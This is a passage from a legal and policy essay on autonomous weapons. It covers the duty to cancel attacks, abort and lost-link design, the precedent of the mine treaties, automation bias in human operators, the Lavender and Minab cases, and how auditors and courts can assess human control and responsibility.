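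Jensen qualifies the comparison when he applies it to autonomous weapons. Although he denies that the law requires human judgment, he thinks all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. He treats this as a design requirement for reviewers to test, but leaves open whether onboard sensors would be enough.

The broader reading relies on Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Quéguiner argues that this is a legal obligation in its own right, not just an introduction to the more specific duties. It covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, so it does not depend on when an attack begins or ends. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that constant care in cyber operations requires "situational awareness at all times", including after the preparatory stage.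 If the same is true of other weapons, attackers need some way to observe an attack while it is happening, which would have little point if they could never act on what they saw.

That last step is an inference, and what constant care requires is unsettled. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, finds it far from clear that the duty requires any minimum of human control. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal made one of the few official attempts to explain the duty. It called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use.

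Hua also argues that requiring a human override at all times could lead to more civilian deaths, because a learning weapon may have better information than its operator and work too fast for anyone to follow. This is a good argument against letting an operator order a strike that the software has rejected, but a much weaker one against an operator who can only stop the weapon, since stopping it cannot cause additional strikes.

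The lawyer David Akerson, whom Hua cites, takes almost the opposite position, arguing that autonomy breaches the duty of constant care because the armed force that owes the duty loses the ability to perform it. This argument is too broad because it would also apply to a gunner, who loses the same ability after firing a shell.

### A weapon that could have carried a radio link

Suppose the launcher system comes in two versions, one with a two-way video link and one without. The link shortens the flight time by ten minutes and gives off signals that the enemy might detect. A commander sends out the version without the link, and forty minutes later villagers report that refugees are entering the area. The commander believes them but cannot contact the aircraft.

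On the narrower reading, the commander has not broken the duty to cancel, because cancelling is now impossible. But the commander's own decision made it impossible, and the rule on choosing means of attack applies to that decision, as the ICRC argues. *Out of the Loop* is much more favourable to autonomous weapons but reaches a similar result. It concludes that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled system would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

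The figures from the discussion of verification suggest that if a person checked every match over the link, the system would strike about 0.2 lorries per search instead of 2.0, and about 1.8 launchers instead of 1.9. A commander who had versions with and without the link would struggle to justify sending the one without it over roads full of lorries.

The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists considerations that affect whether a precaution is feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the need to save certain weapons for later. An army with only a few weapons with a communications link could reasonably keep them for populated areas and use weapons without one over empty desert.

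The rule on choosing means cannot require a commander to use a version of the weapon with a radio link if the army never bought one. According to Quéguiner, the duty to verify targets does not oblige a party to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, and presumably a party does not have to own radio links either. A commander who has only the version without a link may have to refuse to use it, because the rules on verification and proportionality still apply.

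The two readings differ most when the link exists but nobody uses it. Suppose the headquarters is short of staff and leaves the screen unattended for the whole search. Under the narrower reading, taken literally, this does not breach the duty to cancel, because the refugees on the screen never became apparent to anyone. An attacker could then escape the duty by not looking. The broader reading is more convincing here, since ignoring an available picture of the target area is not taking constant care. This does not mean that every munition must carry a link, since a link on a Harpy over an uninhabited desert might not save anyone.

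### Ways to stop a weapon, and how they fail

Engineers can give a weapon several ways to stop, and most designs will need more than one.

| Method | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human abort command | A person watching sends a signal to break off | The enemy jams the signal, or it arrives too late |
| Human consent before each strike | The weapon holds fire until a person approves | The situation changes after the approval |
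| Machine-applied abort conditions | The software breaks off if it detects, for example, a bus near the target | It misses the bus, or the enemy imitates the condition |
| Lost-link behaviour | The weapon follows a stored plan when contact ends | The plan lets it carry on unsupervised, or the enemy uses jamming to stop it |
| Expiry time | The weapon stops searching after a set period | Civilians arrive before the time is up |
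| Diversion to a safe point | The weapon flies to a place that staff have checked | People have moved there, or the weapon cannot reach it |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The weapon destroys or disables itself | Debris falls on people, or the mechanism does not work |

Several of these methods are already in service. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The operator of the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, can call off an attack and send the munition back to circling. The US Navy can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight by satellite. Britain's Brimstone anti-armour missile can destroy itself if it finds no target in the area its user set.

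If the enemy jams the signal, a weapon that needs an operator's consent will not strike, but one that strikes unless an operator aborts it will go ahead. Requiring consent is therefore safer over populated areas. The weapon still needs an abort command, because an operator who approves a strike 25 seconds before impact has not approved hitting a lorry that arrives 10 seconds later.

An autonomous weapon can apply abort conditions without receiving a signal. *Out of the Loop* describes these conditions as "shut-down criteria" that make the system either disengage or ask an operator for guidance. It suggests that the commander could set limits on expected civilian harm before launch, and perhaps adjust them by radio if intelligence reports displaced civilians in the area.

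Sassòli and Quintin doubt that programmers can easily formalise everything that convinces a person to interrupt an attack. They also warn that an enemy can imitate the signs the software detects. If a system that attacks launchers breaks off whenever it detects a red cross, launcher crews may paint red crosses on their vehicles. The law forbids misuse of the emblem, but the software cannot distinguish misuse from genuine use. If engineers respond by making the software ignore red crosses, they endanger real ambulances.

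A radio link may also let the enemy take control of a munition. *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes several missiles in flight. The attacker redirects one after learning something new about its target, the two sides struggle for control of another, and the defenders hack into the network and redirect two more. If the launcher system accepted new targets by radio, a forged command could send a munition into a town.

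Engineers could reduce this danger by designing the link to accept only commands that reduce the use of force, such as stopping the search or shrinking its area. Staff would choose the safe points for diversion before launch, so that nobody could add one in flight. A forged command could still prevent an attack on a launcher, but it could not create a new target. Strict authentication would make forgery harder, but it could also delay or block a genuine order to stop. It therefore makes sense to require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack.

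### What the law on mines already requires

Governments made rules for weapons beyond their users' control long before munitions carried radio links. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The rule for drifting mines is a close precedent for a weapon that loses its radio link, because the one-hour limit starts when control ends.

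Under the 1996 amended protocol on mines, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically when its battery runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails in 10% of cases, the backup can fail in at most 1% of cases to meet that limit (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

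A backup that depends on the same clock or circuit as the main mechanism would not provide this protection. Reviewers of the launcher system should therefore check whether a single fault could disable both its expiry timer and its self-destruct mechanism. The 30-day period is too long for an aircraft that searches for an hour, but setting a maximum failure rate and requiring a separate backup would work well for it too.

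In its proposals for autonomous weapons, the ICRC borrows this protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines almost word for word. It proposes that a weapon its users cannot monitor and deactivate in time should have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. Both the proposal and the protocol are weaker than the one-hour rule of 1907, because the attacker decides how long the weapon still serves a military purpose. A fixed expiry time would be easier to check.

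The history of mines also shows the limits of this approach. A self-destructing mine can still kill anyone who steps on it before the timer runs out. Most states eventually decided that such restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. Similarly, an expiry time on the launcher system would not protect a lorry driver whom the software mistakes for a launcher crew in the first ten minutes.

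### The last 25 seconds

The time available to stop a munition can be very short. Suppose a munition from the launcher system begins its final run 1,500 metres from a launcher and flies at 60 metres per second, so that it hits after 25 seconds. A civilian lorry then pulls up beside the launcher. These figures, like the following delays, are assumptions:

- The video reaches the operator after 1 second.
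- The operator takes 5 seconds to notice the lorry.
- The operator takes 5 seconds to decide.
- The command reaches the munition after 1 second.
- The munition needs 3 seconds to turn away.

The total is 15 seconds, in which the munition travels 900 metres. A human operator can therefore save the lorry only if it appears while the munition is still more than 900 metres away.

If an onboard check takes 0.2 seconds, the only other delay is the 3-second turn, so the munition needs 3.2 seconds, or about 190 metres. The table compares this with other arrangements. Its last column assumes that the lorry is equally likely to appear at any moment of the run, and that the person or software always recognises it.

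| Arrangement | Time needed | Distance covered | Lorries saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 15 seconds | 900 m | 40% |
| Operator, with 3-second delays in both directions | 19 seconds | 1,140 m | 24% |
| Operator, with a software alert and a rule agreed in advance | 7 seconds | 420 m | 72% |
| Onboard check | 3.2 seconds | about 190 m | 87% |
| Onboard check that disarms the warhead in 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | about 18 m | 99% |

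In the third arrangement, the alert cuts the time for noticing the lorry to 1 second. A rule the commander set earlier, such as "break off if any civilian vehicle comes within 50 metres", cuts the time for deciding to 1 second because it leaves the operator less to think about. Disarming the warhead is even quicker because the munition does not need to turn, but the munition would still crash at 60 metres per second and leave explosives on the ground.

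The operator's chance of saving a lorry also depends on the munition's speed. At 100 metres per second, the run takes 15 seconds, so the operator could save only a lorry that appeared at the very start. At 40 metres per second, the run takes 37.5 seconds and the operator could save 60% of the lorries, but the launcher's crew would have more time to drive away or shoot the munition down.

The onboard check is faster than an operator but not necessarily better at recognising lorries. It would have to recognise only about 46% of them to save as many as an operator who never missed one. Using both can save more lorries than using either alone. If the operator recognised every lorry and the check recognised half, the operator would save 40% and the check would save half of the 47% that arrive too late for the operator but in time for the check, for a total of about 64%.

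An onboard check will sometimes break off an attack unnecessarily, perhaps because it mistakes a shadow for a lorry. This may delay the attack by a minute if the munition can circle and try again, but otherwise the attacker loses the munition and possibly the launcher too. Engineers can therefore make the check more cautious on munitions that can return to circling.

NATO's bombing of a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, on 12 April 1999 shows how little time there can be to cancel an attack. A passenger train came onto the bridge while a guided bomb was in flight. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the train appeared with less than a second to go. The committee that reviewed the bombing considered a longer estimate, but even that probably left less than seven or eight seconds. Under the assumptions for the launcher system, an operator would have noticed the train after six seconds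 and would still have been deciding when the bomb hit.

The crew then dropped a second bomb on the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second. A crew that has just watched a train come onto the bridge has a much stronger reason to stop than it had with the first bomb, and more time to do it. For a system with several munitions, a compulsory pause after each strike would give people time to cancel the next one, and the pause could be longer if the first strike did not go as planned.

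### Whether a machine's abort is enough

If the onboard check turns the munition away from the lorry, the attacker has complied with Article 57(2)(b) in that instance, because the provision requires somebody or something to stop the attack and the software has done so. If the check fails, compliance depends on whether people took all feasible steps to prevent the strike. The ICRC is right that relying on such a feature is not enough, if only because the weapon cannot detect many of the reasons to stop an attack.

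| What changes during the search | Can an onboard sensor detect it? | Can people find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry stops beside the launcher | Often, if the software recognises it | Yes, if they are watching early enough |
| Refugees set out towards the area | Not until they arrive | Yes, from reports or other aircraft |
| The launcher's crew agree by radio to surrender | No | Yes, if the message reaches the right officer |
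| A ceasefire begins | No | Yes |
| The front moves and the launcher no longer threatens the town | No | Yes, from headquarters |

In the last example, the military advantage has shrunk even though nothing near the launcher has changed. An abort condition cannot account for this unless someone updates it during the flight.

*Out of the Loop* argues that an autonomous attack can be lawful because people make the value judgments when they program the system, adjust it or order it into battle. But it also warns that the longer the system operates after the last human input, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect. Its argument is therefore convincing for the final seconds of an attack, when the commander's judgment is still recent, but much less so for a search that has been running for fifty minutes.

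Sassòli and Quintin add that software must pass the comparison with soldiers in every given attack, even if it is better overall.

An operator has too little time to call off the attack if a lorry appears in the last 900 metres, but software may be able to. If an onboard check is available and works reasonably well, an attacker who leaves it out may be failing to take a feasible precaution. Over a populated area, the duty to spare civilians could therefore require both a person to watch the search and software that can break off the final run.

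When the operator's decision conflicts with the software's output, the safest rule is that either may stop the strike. An operator may still want to attack after the software has broken off, perhaps because the target is a launcher about to fire on a town. That would be a new strike, so the operator should have to identify the target and weigh the likely harm again. Doing so takes time and information that a busy operator may not have.

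### Whether losing the link should end the attack

Losing the link to a weapon prevents people from monitoring or stopping it, but does not by itself trigger the duty to cancel, because it does not make the target unlawful. The strongest military objection to ending the attack when the link is lost is that a cheap jammer would then protect every launcher within its range.

Whether a weapon should carry on after losing its link to the operator depends on how much the supervision was contributing. Suppose an operator checks every match in the launcher search, and the link fails after 30 minutes. If the system stops then, it will have struck about 0.1 lorries on average. If it strikes every match for the remaining half hour, it will hit about one more launcher and one more lorry. Without the link, the system is in effect the unsupervised weapon that the commander could hardly have justified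 sending.

The default for such a search should therefore be to stop selecting targets when the link fails. The one-hour rule on drifting mines is one precedent. Another is the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms attack only targets an operator had already selected if communications failed. The directive did not apply this restriction to weapons approved as autonomous, but similar reasoning applies whenever an attack is lawful only because somebody is supervising it.

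The default needs some exceptions. Hills and weather often interrupt a signal for a few seconds, so the system could hold fire and try to reconnect before aborting the attack. Once a munition is within 900 metres of its target, the operator can no longer intervene, so its onboard check should determine whether it breaks off. A ship's defensive gun may have to keep firing at incoming missiles, because the crew could die if it stopped, and civilians are unlikely to be nearby.

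The commander could also authorise the system to continue without a link, but only before launch and for a stated period. The commander would have to judge that an unsupervised search was lawful, using the error rates for the software alone. *Out of the Loop* notes that commanders who expect jamming, or who send a weapon under water, should recognise that the launch will probably be their last chance to decide. If they have good reason to think a link will fail, they cannot count on it to correct mistakes.

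Ending the attack must also be safe. Jensen quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja's view that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when its communications fail. Operators have lost control of drones before, as in September 2009, when the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over northern Afghanistan. If the launcher system blew up wherever its signal failed, it could endanger a village. It would be better to disarm the munitions, fly to a safe point and land or self-destruct there, self-destructing in the air only as a last resort.

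These rules would still let the enemy end some searches by jamming. The attacker can reduce how often this happens by using a link that is harder to jam, or by confining the search to places where the software would be accurate enough without supervision. If neither is possible, the commander may need to use a different weapon.

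## Whether the supervising operator can exercise control

A radio link lets an operator refuse a strike, but it protects nobody if the operator approves nearly every match. One launcher system produces only about four matches an hour, so an operator can easily check them. An army that owns many such systems will be tempted to give one person several to watch, since the software already performs most of the tasks.

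### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and that the aircraft's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

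In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey blames the shootdowns on the pressure to veto quickly. The Tornado case suggests that training also matters, because people who have learned to trust a classification may not question it even if they have a full minute to do so.

Operators of other air-defence systems face similar conditions. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites an estimate that 89 states have such systems. Their operators may have nothing useful to do for long periods, then have to act within a couple of seconds using software too complex for them to follow. Bode argues that decades of using these weapons have gradually led states to accept a reduced human role. If that is right, the long acceptance of guns like the Phalanx is weaker evidence of adequate control by their crews than it seems.

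### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

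Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill in two experiments with 558 participants, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them again without its mark. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

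Trained experts with a proper view of the evidence do better. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

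Expertise does not remove the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 21).

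We cannot apply a rate from these results to the launcher search, because most of the participants were civilians and none of them risked killing anyone or being killed. But the contrast between the robot experiment and the pathology study suggests that people defer more when they have little evidence of their own. An operator who sees one grainy image more closely resembles the participants in the robot experiment, while one who can replay the video and switch sensors more closely resembles the pathologists.

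The design of the interface also matters. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators were significantly less accurate when the software proposed a single solution for approval and that solution was wrong. Sharkey therefore rejects any arrangement in which a person merely approves the software's choice. This is too strict as a general rule, because the pathologists did better with advice than without it. But the experiment is a good reason to have operators record their own identification before they see the software's.

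### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wider use.

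The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must independently verify each target under international law and the military's own directives.

Both sides therefore agree that analysts used software to process information about suspected militants. The 20-second and 90% figures are allegations by anonymous insiders, and the army has not published decision logs that could confirm or refute them. Human Rights Watch reports in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it documented four digital tools used by Israel in Gaza that relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this does not establish how long officers spent on each check.

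If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly, though not everyone on the list was necessarily attacked. The purpose of the reported check is at least as worrying as its brevity, because checking that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian, however long it takes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

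President Trump blamed Iran. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) report that journalists found evidence of a Tomahawk missile, a weapon that only the United States has in this war. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

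The accounts also agree that the intelligence was out of date. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base sharing a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

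#### The disputed role of Maven

Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. The first detailed account of the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), played down Maven's role. It quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. These sources thought the compound had probably come from a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the entry. Software that compared the images might have caught the mistake.

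In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, according to Torpey. The system took in the outdated entry and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Staff spent minutes on target-list work that had once taken hours.

Three sources who spoke to CNN in July described almost the opposite of automation bias. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be true of different staff or different software, but neither can be confirmed until the Pentagon publishes its findings. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that it had not done so by 26 November.

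Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may still have had no real chance of noticing the school.

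Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, although this does not establish that its absence caused the strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself.

#### The people who could have checked

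The human safeguards had become much weaker before the war. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had lost roughly 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Individual decisions could take longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and staff had prepared many targets in advance. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmation.

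Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. This argument is convincing where the attacker chose the pace. A commander can usually postpone a strike on a fixed compound on the first day of a planned campaign, but a ship's crew cannot postpone its response to an incoming missile.

Minab provides little evidence of how well AI recognises objects, because the building was where the database said it was. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures are old for such software. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased when the United States introduced it, but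 that does not prove the software caused the increase.

### When software assembles the evidence

An operator can check a proposed target only against the evidence on the screen. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that systems built on large language models may choose and interpret that evidence themselves. For example, a commander could ask such a system to identify which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The system might direct a drone to take a closer look, decide which of two conflicting sensors to trust, and present the most likely truck with its reasoning.

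The commander would still approve any action, but Davidovic thinks this approval has little effect, because the software has already determined what to look for and what the results mean. Discarded evidence never reaches the commander. She concludes that some of these systems are incompatible with human control when they help to direct lethal force, although she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them.

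Human intelligence staff also select and summarise evidence for commanders, so relying on a summary cannot by itself make a decision meaningless. But a commander can question the staff, and different officers may notice different things. Software could support similar questioning if it showed the raw sensor data and the evidence against its conclusion. Reviewing this material would take time, though, and speed is the main reason for buying the software.

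### One operator and twenty systems

Suppose that the army sends out 20 launcher systems, each searching its own area under the conditions assumed earlier, and that one operator must approve every strike. On average, each system matches 1.9 launchers and 2.0 lorries an hour. The operator therefore receives:

- 20 × 1.9 = 38 launchers
- 20 × 2.0 = 40 lorries
- 78 matches in total, or one every 46 seconds

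An operator who approves 95% of the matches approves about 74 of them. Only 38 of the matches are launchers, so at least 36 of those approved must be lorries, even if every refusal was correct. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other approval rates.

| Share of matches approved | Matches approved | Lorries among them, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74 | 36 |
| 80% | 62 | 24 |
| 60% | 47 | 9 |
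| 49% | 38 | 0 |

A person who rejects 90% of the lorries and 5% of the launchers, as assumed in the discussion of verification, would approve about 36 launchers and 4 lorries, or 51% of the matches. It is unclear whether anyone could work that accurately in 46 seconds.

Even 46 seconds is optimistic, because matches do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time *s*, the average wait before a check begins is

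ρ × *s* / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the hour that the checks take up. With 30-second checks, ρ is 65% and a match waits 28 seconds on average. With 40-second checks, ρ rises to 87% and the average wait to 130 seconds. Those extra ten seconds of care make each match wait more than four times as long, while launchers drive away and the queue on the screen grows. The operator will feel strong pressure to hurry.

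If a proper check takes two minutes, 78 matches require 156 minutes of work every hour. The army would need at least three operators, and more to avoid long queues. It could also launch fewer systems or use better software. With the second sensor described earlier, which passes 95% of matched launchers and 5% of matched lorries, the 20 systems would produce about 38 matches an hour, only 2 of them lorries. But an operator who sees a lorry only once in half an hour may stop expecting one, and so may not check more carefully despite the lighter workload.

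If the operator approves everything, the results are almost the same as if the systems were operating autonomously.

### How an auditor can detect nominal control

Sharkey's conditions for real control include awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate and a way to stop the attack quickly. An auditor cannot observe active thought but can look for signs of its absence.

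| What the auditor examines | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It is well above the share of matches that are really launchers | Few lorries were on the road that day |
| Time per decision | Most decisions take a few seconds, even when the image is unclear | The operator had already been watching the vehicle |
| Planted test cases | The operator approves many planted lorries | The planted images are unrealistic |
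| Refusals | Superiors overrule or penalise people who refuse | Those people often refused without looking |
| Aborted attacks | There are none, although civilians often entered the area | The munitions were always too close to turn away |

The approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches were correct. An approval rate of 95% would be excellent if 95% of the matches were launchers. An operator can also reach a plausible rate without examining the matches, but one who rejected half of the 78 at random would approve about 20 lorries.

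Planted test cases can detect this. Airport security services insert fictional images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners examine. An army could mix recordings of known lorries into the operator's queue, provided that the software prevents the approval of a test case from releasing a munition. It should also include recordings of real launchers, because an operator who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

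Suppose an auditor plants 30 lorries over several shifts and expects the operator to reject at least 24. An operator who recognises 90% of lorries has about a 97% chance of passing, while one who rejects half of them at random has less than a 0.1% chance. Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake, since even the good operator would achieve it only about 4% of the time. The tests should be spread over busy and quiet periods, because someone who does well with four matches an hour may fail with 78.

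The power to refuse is harder to measure. An auditor can compare the appraisals and later postings of operators who often refuse with those of operators who rarely do, and can read what commanders wrote to operators after a launcher escaped. Anonymous interviews would also help. If an approval takes one click but a refusal requires a written explanation to a superior, the army is discouraging refusals even though its rules permit them.

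Operators may also adapt to the audit, for instance by waiting 15 seconds before every click or rejecting a few matches to lower their approval rate. Auditors should therefore compare several signs and keep the timing of planted cases secret. If they find a problem, the first remedy is usually to reduce the workload rather than punish the operator who could not cope with it.

### What to record

Armed forces can easily lose, or never create, the records an auditor needs. A munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so the system should send its data to the operator's station or to the aircraft that released it. If jamming prevents this, the aircraft can store the data until it returns.

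Before activation, staff should record the software version, the target profile, the error rates they relied on, the age of the traffic count, the limits they set, and the commander's reasons for thinking the expected harm acceptable. During the search, the system should save each match exactly as the operator saw it, with the software's confidence score, the length of the queue, the time of the decision and any warning on the screen. It should also save refusals and aborts, and the name of anyone who overruled them. Afterwards, staff should record what the munition hit.

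It is important to save what the operator actually saw, because that view is the one that matters legally and investigators usually have a much better picture. With a sharp satellite image and a week to study it, they may think a mistake was obvious when the operator saw only a blurred shape for ten seconds.

For planned targets, the record should include the date of the underlying intelligence and any note that contradicts it, wherever analysts stored that note. At Minab, a complete log of the final approval could have shown whether the software displayed a warning and who dismissed it, but it would not by itself have revealed the 2019 remark.

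These records will contain military secrets, and publishing them could help an enemy deceive the software. Independent investigators with security clearance could still examine them. An attacking force should not be able to edit the records or choose which ones investigators see, so an office outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

### Who is responsible afterwards

#### Intent

A mistaken strike on a civilian is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack against them. The statute generally treats people as intending a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

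In the example, an operator who honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher does not intend to attack civilians. But a commander who has seen the 95% approval rate and understands the calculation knows that the next hour will almost certainly bring strikes on lorries, though not which lorries will be hit. A prosecutor could argue that these strikes will follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander directed the attack at launchers and that the lorries were hit by mistake. It is uncertain how a court would decide.

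Recklessness would be easier to prove, since it means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians in *Galić*, but in *Bemba* in 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court rejected it as a general standard under the Rome Statute.

The UN mission on Iran described recklessness by the United States at Minab. Torpey reports that the mission found the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Torpey says launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes says making a civilian object the object of an attack. The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard a criminal court needs to convict. Neither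 the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

#### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the machine's choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Under criminal law, this problem arises when each person involved knows too little to have the required intent. The programmers know about fog, the commander knows about the traffic, and the operator sees a single image.

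A common reply is that commanders are already responsible for forces they do not control from moment to moment. The Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so a commander cannot escape liability by ignoring the audit reports.

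This reply works only if a subordinate of the commander has committed a crime. If an operator deliberately approves strikes on lorries, a commander who tolerates it may also be liable. But an operator who makes honest mistakes has committed no crime for which the commander can answer. Treating the weapon as the subordinate does not help, because software cannot form the intent that makes a killing a war crime.

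Investigators can still examine the commander's own decisions, including activating 20 systems and assigning them one operator. This is a better answer to Sparrow than command responsibility because it does not depend on someone else's crime. Investigators must prove what the commander knew, which makes the records important. But if the commander was merely careless, the gap in criminal responsibility remains.

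That gap existed before autonomous weapons. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Autonomy can make such outcomes more common by dividing knowledge among more people. States can respond by giving named officers specific duties, such as checking how old a traffic count is or limiting an operator's workload, and by using military law to punish officers who neglect those duties, even when nobody intended harm.

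#### The state

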